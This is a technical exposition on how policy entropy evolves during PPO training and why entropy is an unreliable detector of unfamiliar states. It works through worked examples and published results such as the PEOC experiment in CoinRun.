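The third term is the entropy bonus, and its coefficient c₂ sets the weight of entropy relative to expected advantage. PPO in this form rewards entropy only in the current state, whereas maximum-entropy RL also counts the entropy of later states when valuing an action. For a single decision, both have the same optimal policy, a softmax with temperature c₂.

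### Why entropy falls in the states an agent visits

When an agent sees the complete state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so training without an entropy bonus pushes the policy toward a single action wherever one action is best. Where two actions are tied for best, any split between them earns the same return, so the objective does not determine the entropy.

A single small update shows how entropy falls. Suppose the policy is a softmax over one adjustable number per action, called a logit. Suppose also that the update is a natural-gradient step, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. For a step size η, the new policy is

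π_new(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(ηA(a)).

If η is small, each probability changes by Δπ(a) ≈ ηπ(a)(A(a) − Ā), where Ā is the average advantage under the policy. The entropy changes by about −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a). Differentiating the entropy also produces the term −Σ Δπ(a), but this is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1. Putting the two expressions together gives

ΔH ≈ −η Σ π(a)(A(a) − Ā) log π(a) = −η Cov(log π, A),

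where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived this relation for language models, but the argument works for any softmax policy. Entropy falls when the likelier actions have the higher advantages, and rises when the unlikely ones do.

For example, suppose a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their advantages are +0.3 and −0.7. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is simply the average of A·log π:

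0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.357) + 0.3 × (−0.7) × (−1.204) ≈ 0.18.

With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 0.018 nats. The exact update lowers the entropy from 0.611 to 0.592, a drop of about 0.019 nats.

If the unlikely action is the better one, with advantages of −0.3 and +0.7, the covariance is −0.18 and the entropy rises by about the same amount. The entropy keeps rising until the two actions are equally likely, at 0.69 nats, and then falls as the better action becomes more likely. An agent that corrects a confident mistake therefore temporarily has high entropy. If the office robot resumed training after the cleaner moved the dock, its entropy at the junction would first rise from 0.17 nats, even though the robot was learning.

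In ordinary training the covariance is mostly positive, because earlier updates have already made the well-rated actions likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this pattern in language models and attributes their steady decline in entropy to it. The paper also gives a more general rule that replaces ηA with the change in each action's logit. Under the ordinary policy gradient, that change has an extra factor of π(a), which slows changes to rare actions. With this factor, the entropy drop in the example would be about 0.007 nats instead of 0.018.

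PPO learns from sampled actions, and rewarding one can raise or lower the policy's entropy, depending on the action's probability. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), raising an action's logit increases entropy if its probability is below e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and decreases entropy if its probability is above that threshold. For the policy (0.7, 0.3), the threshold is 0.54, so rewarding the first action lowers the entropy and rewarding the second raises it. Penalising an action has the opposite effect. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly splits an update's effect on entropy into the advantage and a factor that depends only on the sampled action and the current policy.

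None of these formulas includes the amount of evidence behind the advantage estimates. Suppose an agent is given the exact values of its two actions at the outset, with the first better by 1, and starts from the policy (0.7, 0.3). After 50 natural-gradient steps with η = 0.1, the policy's entropy has fallen from 0.61 to 0.02 nats, although the agent has received no new information about the actions.

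The formulas give one reason to expect entropy to track familiarity. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyse a policy that stores separate logits for every state. In their version of the relation, the change in a state's entropy is proportional to how often the agent visits that state. If the agent in the last example faced the same choice in a side corridor it visited a tenth as often, its entropy there would still be 0.51 nats. With separate logits, a state the agent never visits keeps its initial entropy. A neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it shares weights between states.

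### How well the covariance rule fits real training runs

The derivation assumes a small step, exact advantages and no clipping. The available tests, all on language models, give conflicting results on how much these assumptions matter. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared the rule's predictions with the actual change in entropy between 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The rule predicted the direction of change correctly for 42 pairs, and its median relative error was 12.7%.

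*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy, both of which fluctuated a lot during training. The paper suggests this may be because the theory assumes stochastic gradient descent, while practical training uses a different optimiser. The comparison of checkpoints may also have shown a clearer relationship because noise from individual steps averaged out between them. So the covariance explains why entropy tends to fall, but relying on it to predict the change at a particular step would be risky.

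### Settings that change entropy without new knowledge

The most obvious such setting is the bonus coefficient, c₂. For two actions a and b whose values differ by Δ, the bonus and the advantages balance when log(π(a)/π(b)) = Δ/c₂. With c₂ = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the log-odds at balance are 100, so the bonus does almost nothing to stop the policy from becoming deterministic. With Δ = 0.01, the log-odds are 1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58 nats. A small bonus therefore preserves entropy mainly where the actions have nearly equal values.

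Rescaling the advantages changes this balance. PPO implementations often subtract the mean advantage of each batch and divide by the standard deviation. If every advantage in a batch is either +0.005 or −0.005, this turns them into +1 and −1. The gap grows from 0.01 to 2, and with the same c₂ the log-odds at the balance rise from 1 to 200. PPO now drives the policy toward one of the two actions, although they are as similar as before and the agent has learned nothing new about them. Without normalisation, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the balance as dividing c₂ by ten.

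Clipping also shifts entropy, because it affects likely and unlikely actions differently. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.024 for an action with probability 0.02 and 1.14 for an action with probability 0.95. No probability can reach 1.14, so the upper clip can stop the rare action from becoming more likely but never the common one, which lowers entropy. The lower limits are 0.016 for the rare action and 0.76 for the common one. The rare action reaches its limit after its log-odds fall by 0.23, whereas the common action's must fall by 1.79. The lower clip therefore mostly stops rare actions from becoming even less likely, which raises entropy.

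Park and colleagues proved that the two clips have these opposite effects under certain conditions. Roughly, the clipped actions must be less likely, on average, than the policy's typical action. They argue that pretrained language models meet this condition because a few words usually hold most of the probability, but stress that not every policy does. For instance, if all actions are equally likely, both effects vanish to first order. Results from language models therefore may not apply to a robot with four actions.

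Park and colleagues trained language models from several families with random rewards, which contain no information about which actions are good. The covariance term is then zero on average, but the clipping terms remain, and the models still moved toward lower entropy. Entropy can therefore fall even when there is nothing to learn. In training on mathematical problems with real rewards, changing the two clipping limits was enough to raise or lower entropy.

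Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, found another way to control entropy in language models. They added a reward term and weighted its samples as if they came from a more or a less random version of the policy, which kept entropy stable. When they drew samples from the altered policy and weighted them back to the original, entropy collapsed, meaning the model became nearly deterministic and largely stopped exploring.

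Chance can also commit a policy to one of several equally good actions, which lowers its entropy. For example, an agent might start with equal probabilities on a two-armed bandit where both arms always give a reward of 1. Whichever arm it pulls first, a basic policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 raises that arm's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The chosen arm's probability rises to 0.73, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. After a second pull, the entropy is 0.52 nats on average, because the agent will probably choose the same arm again.

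PPO would avoid this if its value function were exact, since both arms would have zero advantage. But an untrained value function may predict a return near 0, so the first reward produces an advantage estimate of about 1 for whichever arm the agent pulled. Later, noise in the advantage estimates can also push the policy toward one arm.

Shared weights can spread such a commitment to other states. In the digit-recognition task from the first section, Dereventsov and colleagues traced the policy-gradient agent's neglect of the digits 2, 7 and 8 to its update rule. When the agent named a digit correctly, the update raised that digit's logit and lowered the logits of all other digits. Because pixel values are never negative, this happened for every image that shared bright pixels with the first. A wrong answer earned zero reward and changed nothing. Early successes with some digits therefore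 made the agent choose them for other images too. The Q-learning agent changed only the score of the digit it had chosen, and lowered that score if it was too high.

### Entropy and competence

Entropy can fall before the agent has found a good policy. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, using a five-by-five grid with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. About 25% of random starting policies ended up at a suboptimal solution. Sampling noise could not have caused this, because they calculated the gradient exactly.

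Once a policy almost always goes to the smaller reward, it is unlikely to recover. The ordinary gradient for an action's logit is proportional to π(a), so an action with a probability of 0.001 has its advantage scaled down by a factor of a thousand. Ahmed and colleagues confirmed that the gradient around such a policy was negligible. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing it cut the share of suboptimal solutions to zero. Without the bonus, a policy that almost always goes to the smaller reward and one that almost always goes to the larger reward both have entropy close to zero, so entropy can't be used to identify which agent is wrong.

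PPO shows a similar pattern in simulated-robot tasks. In *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2022) observed that the policy's entropy declined during training even when the return was still poor. When they changed the update to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to the mean of the Gaussian policy before calculating action probabilities, entropy rose early in training and stayed up. Across 12 tasks, these higher-entropy agents had an average normalised return more than three times that of standard PPO.

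More recently, language-model researchers have also treated early entropy collapse as a common problem, but they disagree about whether better performance makes it unavoidable. Park and colleagues argue that it does not, since their changes to clipping preserved entropy and improved exploration.

Good policies can also remain quite random after long training. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on four Atari games. They needed imperfect demonstrators for a study of imitation, so they stopped some agents after 1.4 to 2 million steps and trained others to convergence at 10 million. They reported entropy at 2 and 10 million steps.

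| Game | Score, early → converged | Entropy in nats, early → converged | Average probability of the top action, converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.1 → 20.9 | 1.20 → 1.25 | 0.49 |
| Boxing | 67.5 → 89.3 | 1.95 → 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Enduro | 150.1 → 389.6 | 1.64 → 1.13 | 0.66 |
| Freeway | 21.9 → 33.3 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.90 |

The converged Pong agent scored 20.9 out of 21, yet its most likely action had an average probability of 0.49. Its entropy was slightly higher than that of the weaker early agent. Duplicate actions probably explain part of this. The usual Atari interface offers six actions in Pong: staying still, moving up and moving down, each with or without the fire button, which does not move the paddle. Pressing the button at random can add up to log 2 (0.69 nats) of entropy without affecting play. Many moves also make little difference while the ball is travelling toward the opponent.

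In the other three games, entropy fell as scores improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early agents were noisier because they had not yet seen some states often enough, which is close to treating entropy as a lack of knowledge. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that longer training lowers entropy wherever actions differ in advantage. Distinguishing the two would require comparing entropy in well-visited and rarely visited states under the same policy, and these averages combine both kinds of state.

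### One standard deviation for all states

For agents that choose real numbers, the policy network's design can determine before training starts whether entropy can vary between states. As the first section noted, a Gaussian policy with one learned σ per action dimension has the same entropy in every state. Schulman and colleagues seem to have used this design in their robot tests, since their network output only the mean action μ.

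PPO still changes σ during training, and a version of the covariance rule applies. The entropy of one action dimension is log σ plus a constant. A natural-gradient step changes it by

Δlog σ ≈ (η/2)·E[A·((a − μ)²/σ² − 1)],

which again equals −η Cov(log π, A). If an action more than one standard deviation from the mean turns out well, the update widens the distribution, and if it turns out badly, the update narrows it. Actions closer to the mean have the opposite effect.

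When all states share one σ, PPO averages these pushes over the states in a batch. A robot that must steer precisely through doorways but can wander in open corridors ends up with the same intermediate σ in both. Its policy's entropy is then the same in every state, so as a detector of unfamiliar states or wrong actions it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 if ties count as half. An entropy bonus doesn't help, because it only raises the shared σ.

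Sometimes the researcher chooses the entropy. In another part of their study, Ahmed and colleagues set σ by hand to measure how randomness affects learning. In two simulated walking tasks, agents with σ above 0.1 reached high rewards faster than agents with σ = 0.1. The researchers then evaluated the learned policies with σ = 0, where every action equals the mean, which changed the entropy but not what the agents had learned.

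Other policies compute σ from the state, so their entropy can differ between states. Rahman and Xue, for example, describe a network that outputs both the mean and the standard deviation. Anyone who plans to monitor a continuous-control agent should therefore check in the code whether σ is a network output or a free parameter.

### Comparing states and comparing training runs

If entropy varies between states, the soundest comparison is between states under one fixed policy. The states then share the same bonus coefficient, clipping limits and length of training, so these settings alone cannot explain why one has higher entropy. The difference may come from the gaps between action values, the number of visits, duplicate actions or chance. Even with several possible causes, this comparison is a fair starting point for testing whether entropy ranks the states usefully.

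The ranking of states by entropy applies only to that policy. Suppose left is better than each of the other three actions by 0.1 at one junction. At a second junction, left and right are equally good, and the other two actions are worse by 3. If c₂ is 1 and training reaches the softmax optimum, the entropies are 1.39 and 0.88 nats, so the first junction looks more uncertain. If c₂ is 0.01, the entropies are almost 0 and 0.69 nats, so the second junction looks more uncertain, even though the agent could know the same action values in both cases.

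Comparisons between training runs are much weaker evidence about uncertainty. *Proximal Policy Gradient* (2020), which modifies PPO's objective, reports returns comparable to PPO's but often higher entropy. Comparisons between tasks are no better. Early in training, the Freeway agent had about a quarter of the converged Pong agent's entropy, although it was far from its own best score. Even if two runs differ only in their random seeds, lower entropy shows only that one agent's policy is closer to deterministic. In Ahmed and colleagues' grid, such a policy could lead to either reward.

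The same applies to two checkpoints from one run. The Boxing agent's mean entropy fell from 1.95 to 1.17 nats with further training, so a fixed threshold of 1.5 nats would be below the mean at the first checkpoint and above it at the second. After any retraining, users have to set the threshold again on states labelled for the kind of uncertainty they want to detect.

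## Unfamiliar states and why entropy can stay low there

PPO training usually lowers entropy in the states an agent visits. Sedlmeier and colleagues built a detector of unfamiliar states on this fact. They reasoned that acting well mostly means acting non-randomly, so a successful agent must have low entropy in the states it trained on. High entropy should then mark states it has never met. They called the detector PEOC, for policy entropy out-of-distribution classifier. It would be perfect if

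H(π(·|s_in)) < H(π(·|s_out))

for every training state s_in and every other state s_out, because a single threshold would then separate the two sets. In practice they expected the two sets of entropies to overlap.

### The missing premise

The argument gives a reason to expect low entropy in familiar states. The detector also needs entropy to stay high in unfamiliar states, and nothing in PPO's objective enforces that. As the previous section noted, entropy would stay high there if every state had its own logits, but it may not in a neural network, where states share weights.

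Suppose the office robot's policy chooses between left and right. It multiplies two features of the camera image by two weights and adds the results to get the log-odds of turning left. Both weights start at 0, so the entropy is 0.69 nats everywhere. The robot then trains at a single junction, where both features equal 1, until both weights reach 2. The log-odds there are now 4 and the entropy is 0.09 nats. At a second junction, which the robot has never visited, the features are 1 and 0.5. The log-odds are 3 and the entropy is 0.19 nats, far below its starting value. At a third junction, also unvisited, both features equal 2. The log-odds are 8 and the entropy is 0.003 nats, even lower than at the junction where the robot trained.

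*XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with demonstrations, treats low entropy in unfamiliar states as a design problem. It describes a network's predictions outside its training data as undefined and warns that a policy copied from demonstrations may be far from uniform there. It proposes a policy network that starts out uniform in every state and remains uniform away from the demonstrations, provided its features are smooth enough. The need for this design suggests that training alone does not ensure high entropy in unfamiliar states.

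### The CoinRun experiment

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested PEOC in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles, chasms and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image. A generator can produce any number of levels, so it is easy to hold some back from training.

The experiment was run 40 times with different random seeds. Each run trained an agent on four levels for 2.5 million steps with PPO2, a widely used implementation of PPO. Only the 8 agents whose return converged to the maximum of 10 were kept. Each of these agents then played its own four levels for about 30,000 steps to provide familiar states, and freshly generated levels for about 10,000 steps to provide unfamiliar ones. The test set combined a third of the familiar states with all the unfamiliar ones, about 10,000 of each.

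They calculated entropy from two versions of each policy, one saved after the first update and one after the last. They compared it with three detectors that do not use the policy and were fitted to the remaining familiar states. One was an autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, are adversarially trained outlier detectors.

| Detector | Median AUROC over 8 runs | Range |
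|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Entropy after the last update | 0.63 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 | |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 | |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 | |

The paper's favourable conclusion rests on the policy saved after the first update, which nobody would deploy. That policy had learned from about 17,000 steps of play, since training made 150 updates in 2.5 million steps. The trained policy, which could finish its levels, had a lower median AUROC than all three rivals. In its worst run it was barely better than chance, and Sedlmeier and colleagues call its performance unreliable.

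If the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar states followed bell curves of equal width, and the threshold wrongly flagged 10% of familiar states, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would catch just over a third of the unfamiliar states. A detector with an AUROC of 0.63 would catch about a fifth.

The result also undercuts the reasoning behind the detector. If entropy is higher in unfamiliar states because training has lowered it in familiar ones, more training should widen the gap. Instead, the ranking of familiar against unfamiliar states got worse. Mean policy entropy did fall over training while return rose, which is presented in the paper as confirmation of its hypothesis, but this shows only that entropy fell in the levels used for training.

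Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers first learn general features of the game's images that happen to separate familiar levels from new ones. Later, the network focuses on features that help it earn reward, which may be less useful for detecting novelty. This hypothesis, which they left to examine later, plausibly explains the decline, but it is less clear how much a network can have learned after one update. Its features may still depend more on its random starting weights than on the game. Because AUROC ignores the size of differences, even tiny ones in a nearly uniform policy could produce a good score.

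The result is harder to interpret because every state from a newly generated level is labelled unfamiliar, even if it looks much like a training state and the agent plays it perfectly. An agent that had learned to play CoinRun in general, rather than just the four training levels, should have low entropy on new levels too, but this test would count that as a detection error. The paper acknowledges the problem and raises the question of how PEOC would behave with a policy that generalises. It describes a desirable detector as one that can distinguish training states, new states the policy can handle and new states it can't, but the AUROC values don't measure whether PEOC can make this three-way distinction.

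Later papers have cited the work without mentioning that the signal was much weaker in the trained policy. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) cites it as having shown that entropy is a useful uncertainty signal. The agent in that paper uses entropy while it is still learning, so the result for the early policy is somewhat relevant, and the paper warns that a policy can become confident without becoming competent. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) lists the work among methods for measuring uncertainty and leaves out its results.

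### Features that training discards

In the strict version of the explanation that Sedlmeier's group proposed, two different images produce the same internal features in the policy network. The network computes action probabilities from those features, so the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, are also the same. Any difference between images that the network discards when computing the features cannot affect the entropy.

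*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. In its main example, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations on tables of slightly different colours. Training makes the policy's features look as if they all came from one unchanging source, so a shift detector finds nothing unusual in them, although it quickly detects a shift in the raw images. This is meant to make the policy ignore colour and so work on tables of any colour.

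The detector doesn't need to flag a new table colour for that robot, because the colour doesn't change what the robot should do. The same is true of the office robot and its orange walls. Missing a change becomes a problem when a feature that never mattered in training begins to matter. If the floors in the robot's building had always been grey or blue, and the colour had never affected the route, its network could learn to ignore floor colour. In a new building where red floors mark the top of a staircase, its entropy would then be no higher on red floors than on grey ones.

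It is uncertain how often ordinary training goes this far. In the table example, a policy trained in the standard way kept colour in its features, and the detector detected the shift there too. That policy still failed when the colours differed greatly from those in training. So a network's features may contain evidence of a shift even when its actions are wrong. Entropy reduces the action probabilities to a single number, so it can miss a change that a detector with access to the features would catch.

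### How networks behave far from their data

Most networks for images use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out what this implies for confidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

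When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the gap between any two logits grows in proportion to α, unless the region's linear function treats both classes identically. As the gaps grow, the largest softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every input x. If the gap between two logits is 0.1α, the entropy is 0.69 nats at α = 1, 0.58 at α = 10 and 0.04 at α = 50.

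The theorem concerns classifiers, but its proof uses only the form of the network, not its training, so it also covers a softmax policy built on a ReLU network. A robot's policy that takes unscaled speeds or distances as input could receive values far larger than any in training, and it could then become nearly deterministic. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues found that the effect can still appear within that limit. They scaled up random-noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. On all four datasets they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

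Their tests with ordinary unfamiliar pictures were less alarming. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. Using this probability to detect the house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.85. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.97 on pictures of clothing and 0.88 on handwritten letters, which look more like digits. For a classifier with 100 classes, the AUROC on house numbers was only 0.71.

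Confidence can also fall systematically as inputs become stranger. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the outputs of image and text models on eight datasets tended to drift toward a constant, which was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the distribution of classes in the training data, which usually has high entropy. Models that predicted a Gaussian distribution likewise gave wider distributions for stranger inputs.

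Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the network's internal signals. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the weights less well, so their signals shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. These biases had come to encode the average answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem about ReLU networks, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, while noisy or rotated pictures are unfamiliar but not large.

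The finding is the best reason to expect policy entropy to rise in unfamiliar states, but it may not carry over to PPO, because the best constant answer depends on what training rewards. Suppose that in the robot's training states, left is the right action half the time, forward 30% of the time and right 20%. A classifier that ignored its input would do best with the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.03 nats. An agent that ignores its input and earns 1 for each correct action has an expected reward equal to the average of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, weighted by how often it takes each action. It does best by always going left, which gives it zero entropy. A PPO agent that reverted to its best constant policy would therefore have lower entropy in unfamiliar states. In CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, that policy might be to run right.

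Whether PPO agents revert in this way is an open question. Kang and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, for future work. They did show that whether reversion is safe can depend on the training objective. In one experiment, a model could name an image's class for a reward of +1 if right and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. An agent that predicted the reward of each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because its predictions reverted toward their averages, which were −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier almost never abstained. An entropy monitor would have missed even the cautious agent's uncertainty, because the agent always took the option with the highest predicted reward and so had zero policy entropy on every image.

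Training can also lower confidence directly. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and penalised confidence on them or on the nearby variations that made the classifier most confident. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but it stayed at 0.85 on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble those in CIFAR-10. Training on noise helps with inputs that look nothing like the training data, but a robot is more likely to meet a corridor that looks almost like one it knows.

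### Robot policies whose uncertainty does rise

In recent work on robot arms, measures close to entropy have risen as failures became more common. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) studies a policy that turns random noise step by step into a sequence of movements. Its uncertainty score measures how strongly this process spreads nearby starting points apart or draws them together. On ten object-handling tasks, the researchers moved the objects progressively further from their usual positions. The success rate fell from 99.6% to 54.7%, then 34.0%, then 10.2%, and the uncertainty score rose with the size of the shift.

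This result gives some support to the idea of measuring a policy's uncertainty from its own output, but it is indirect evidence about entropy. The score broadly agreed with an entropy calculated from sampled actions once the movement had largely taken shape, but it separated the shifted conditions best earlier, when the movement was still mostly noise. Neither measure came from a PPO policy. The test also changed only the position of objects, by controlled amounts, which makes a steady trend easier to find than in a mixture of shifts.

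*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also uses action entropy, for robots that learned by imitation. It notes that the spread of a robot's proposed movements is a poor measure of uncertainty by itself. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a robot that has learned both routes will propose widely different movements without being uncertain. The method therefore calculates entropy in a way meant to capture the robot's intention, and pairs this score with a separate one based on the robot's observations.

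In CoinRun, the trained policy's AUROC was above 0.5 in all eight runs, so entropy tended to be higher on new levels and can carry information about unfamiliarity. But the amount of information varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seeds and levels, and a user could not tell from a single run's training curves how informative its entropy was.

### Inputs that someone has altered

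An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to mislead a model. Kang and colleagues noted that such inputs are an exception to their finding, because models don't drift toward a cautious average on them. In the tests by Hein and colleagues, ordinary classifiers were almost completely confident about images altered in this way. When confidence was used to detect altered images, its AUROC was 0.03 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.004 for one trained on house numbers. These values are far below chance (0.5), which means the classifiers were nearly always more confident about altered images than about genuine ones.

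A softmax policy is open to the same problem, because it too turns an image into logits. Someone who can alter what an agent sees may be able to produce a confident wrong action, and low entropy then gives false reassurance. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of agents that control continuous movements, includes an attack that instead raises the policy's entropy, on the grounds that a little extra randomness can add up to unstable forces, missed contacts or inaccurate reaching, even if the average action stays correct. An entropy monitor might catch that attack, but it offers no protection against an attacker who knows about the monitor and aims for low entropy.

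### Changes that the current observation does not show

Better training might improve how a network extrapolates, but a memoryless policy computes its action probabilities from the current observation alone. A change that doesn't alter that observation therefore can't affect the entropy, even with an ideal network.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a useful way to list what can change. They break one step of interaction into the factors that generate it:

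p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′).

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A distribution shift is a change in at least one of the five factors. The first factor stands for the initial state of an episode, including the scene layout, since later states follow from the other factors.

| What changes | Example for the office robot | Can entropy respond? |
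|---|---|---|
| Initial state | It starts in a new wing | Yes, if the images differ |
| Observation mechanism | Someone replaces the camera | Yes, if the images differ |
| Policy implementation | The network runs at lower numerical precision | Yes, even for familiar images |
| Transition dynamics | The floor becomes more slippery | Only through later images |
| Reward mechanism | The dock loses power but looks the same | No |

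New CoinRun levels change the initial state, so the PEOC experiment covers one row of this table. Wibowo and colleagues argue that evidence of robustness under one kind of shift doesn't establish robustness under another, and the same caution applies to detectors.

The change in policy implementation differs from the other changes because it alters the action probabilities themselves. A robot moved to a cheaper chip might show higher entropy in a corridor it has crossed many times. The higher entropy would then indicate a real change in the implementation, but not an unfamiliar place.

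A change in dynamics doesn't affect the policy's entropy until it leads the agent to a different state. At the junction from the first section, the robot's policy has an entropy of 0.17 nats, and this stays the same if its wheels begin to slip on four steps in five instead of one in five. Prashant and colleagues distinguish this case, where a familiar-looking environment behaves differently, from one where the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training. They describe shifts in dynamics as undetectable by uncertainty estimation. That is true of any single observation but too strong for a whole trip, because a robot that slides into a corner it has never seen may have high entropy there.

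Average entropy over a trip can also change when no individual state looks new. Suppose the robot spends 90% of its time in corridors, where its entropy is 0.17 nats, and 10% in doorways, where it is 0.94, for an average of 0.25. If slippery floors make it struggle in doorways, so that it spends 30% of its time there, the average rises to 0.40. If it struggles in corridors instead, the average falls, so a user has to watch for changes in both directions.

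Two changes can even cancel out in an agent's first observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and its camera image is mirrored. It still sees "left" 70% of the time, so its first observations have the same distribution as before. The change can be detected only once the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way. A memoryless policy can't detect it because it can't compare one picture with the next.

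Policy entropy does not reveal a change in reward that the agent cannot observe. A trained agent usually receives no reward signal in use, and a policy with fixed weights would not react to one unless it were part of the observation. The robot will therefore drive to the unpowered dock every evening with the same low entropy. Entropy can also stay low when the trained behaviour differs from the designer's goal, as when a CoinRun agent that has only found the coin at the far right runs past one placed elsewhere.

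### Hedging that ordinary training does not teach

An agent that takes its own ignorance into account would have a good reason for its entropy to rise in unfamiliar states. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes what such an agent should do in new situations and explains why standard methods don't produce this behaviour.

They describe a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training for the highest return teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread a map drawn in an unfamiliar style. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been the better habit, even though it was not the best choice in any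 training zoo.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot's training data don't determine how to read every map, so the location is effectively hidden from the robot. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this with a posterior over environments, given the training data. Each test episode takes place in one environment drawn from the posterior, and the agent has to act without knowing which. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP, after the partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions with hidden information. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return in new situations.

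In a second example, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. Each wrong guess loses the agent 1 point, and it tries again with the same picture. On the training pictures, the best policy names the correct label at once. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent with deep Q-learning, and when it guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating the same guess. Variants that switched to random guesses after an error, or worked down the list of labels, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

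The best policy without memory chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, the same rule as for the cookie jars earlier. If the data leave a 64% chance that a picture shows a sneaker and a 36% chance that it shows a boot, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should say "sneaker" 57% of the time. Its policy entropy is 0.68 nats. If the chances were 99% and 1%, the entropy would be 0.31 nats, and if the agent were sure, it would be zero. For this agent, high entropy would mean a lack of knowledge, so the idea behind PEOC would be sound.

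Ordinary training doesn't teach an agent to hedge in unfamiliar states. By the end of training it knows the label of every picture it practises on, so hedging only lowers its reward. An entropy bonus rewards randomness regardless of what the agent knows. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse in new situations than the best policy. In their example, a maze-solving agent should walk straight through mazes like those in training and wander at random in mazes it can't interpret, but a general-purpose bonus can't teach it when to do which. There are exceptions, such as the cookie jars with a suitably designed reward.

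An agent doesn't have to act randomly to hedge well, either. As with the cookie jars, an agent with memory does best by trying the most likely label first and then the next most likely, so its policy entropy is zero at every step. A zookeeper that always checks the windows also has zero policy entropy. So even an agent that handled its ignorance perfectly could have low entropy in an unfamiliar state.

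Ghosh and colleagues measured return rather than entropy, but their experiments show how badly a trained policy can do in new levels. They used Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, and trained on 200 levels per game. When they trained PPO on only 50 levels of Maze, its return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. A random agent eventually wanders out of an unfamiliar maze, but an agent that confidently repeats a wrong turn may not, which could explain the drop. This would fit the CoinRun result, in which the nearly untrained policy also had the more informative entropy, but it is a guess without entropy measurements from the same mazes.

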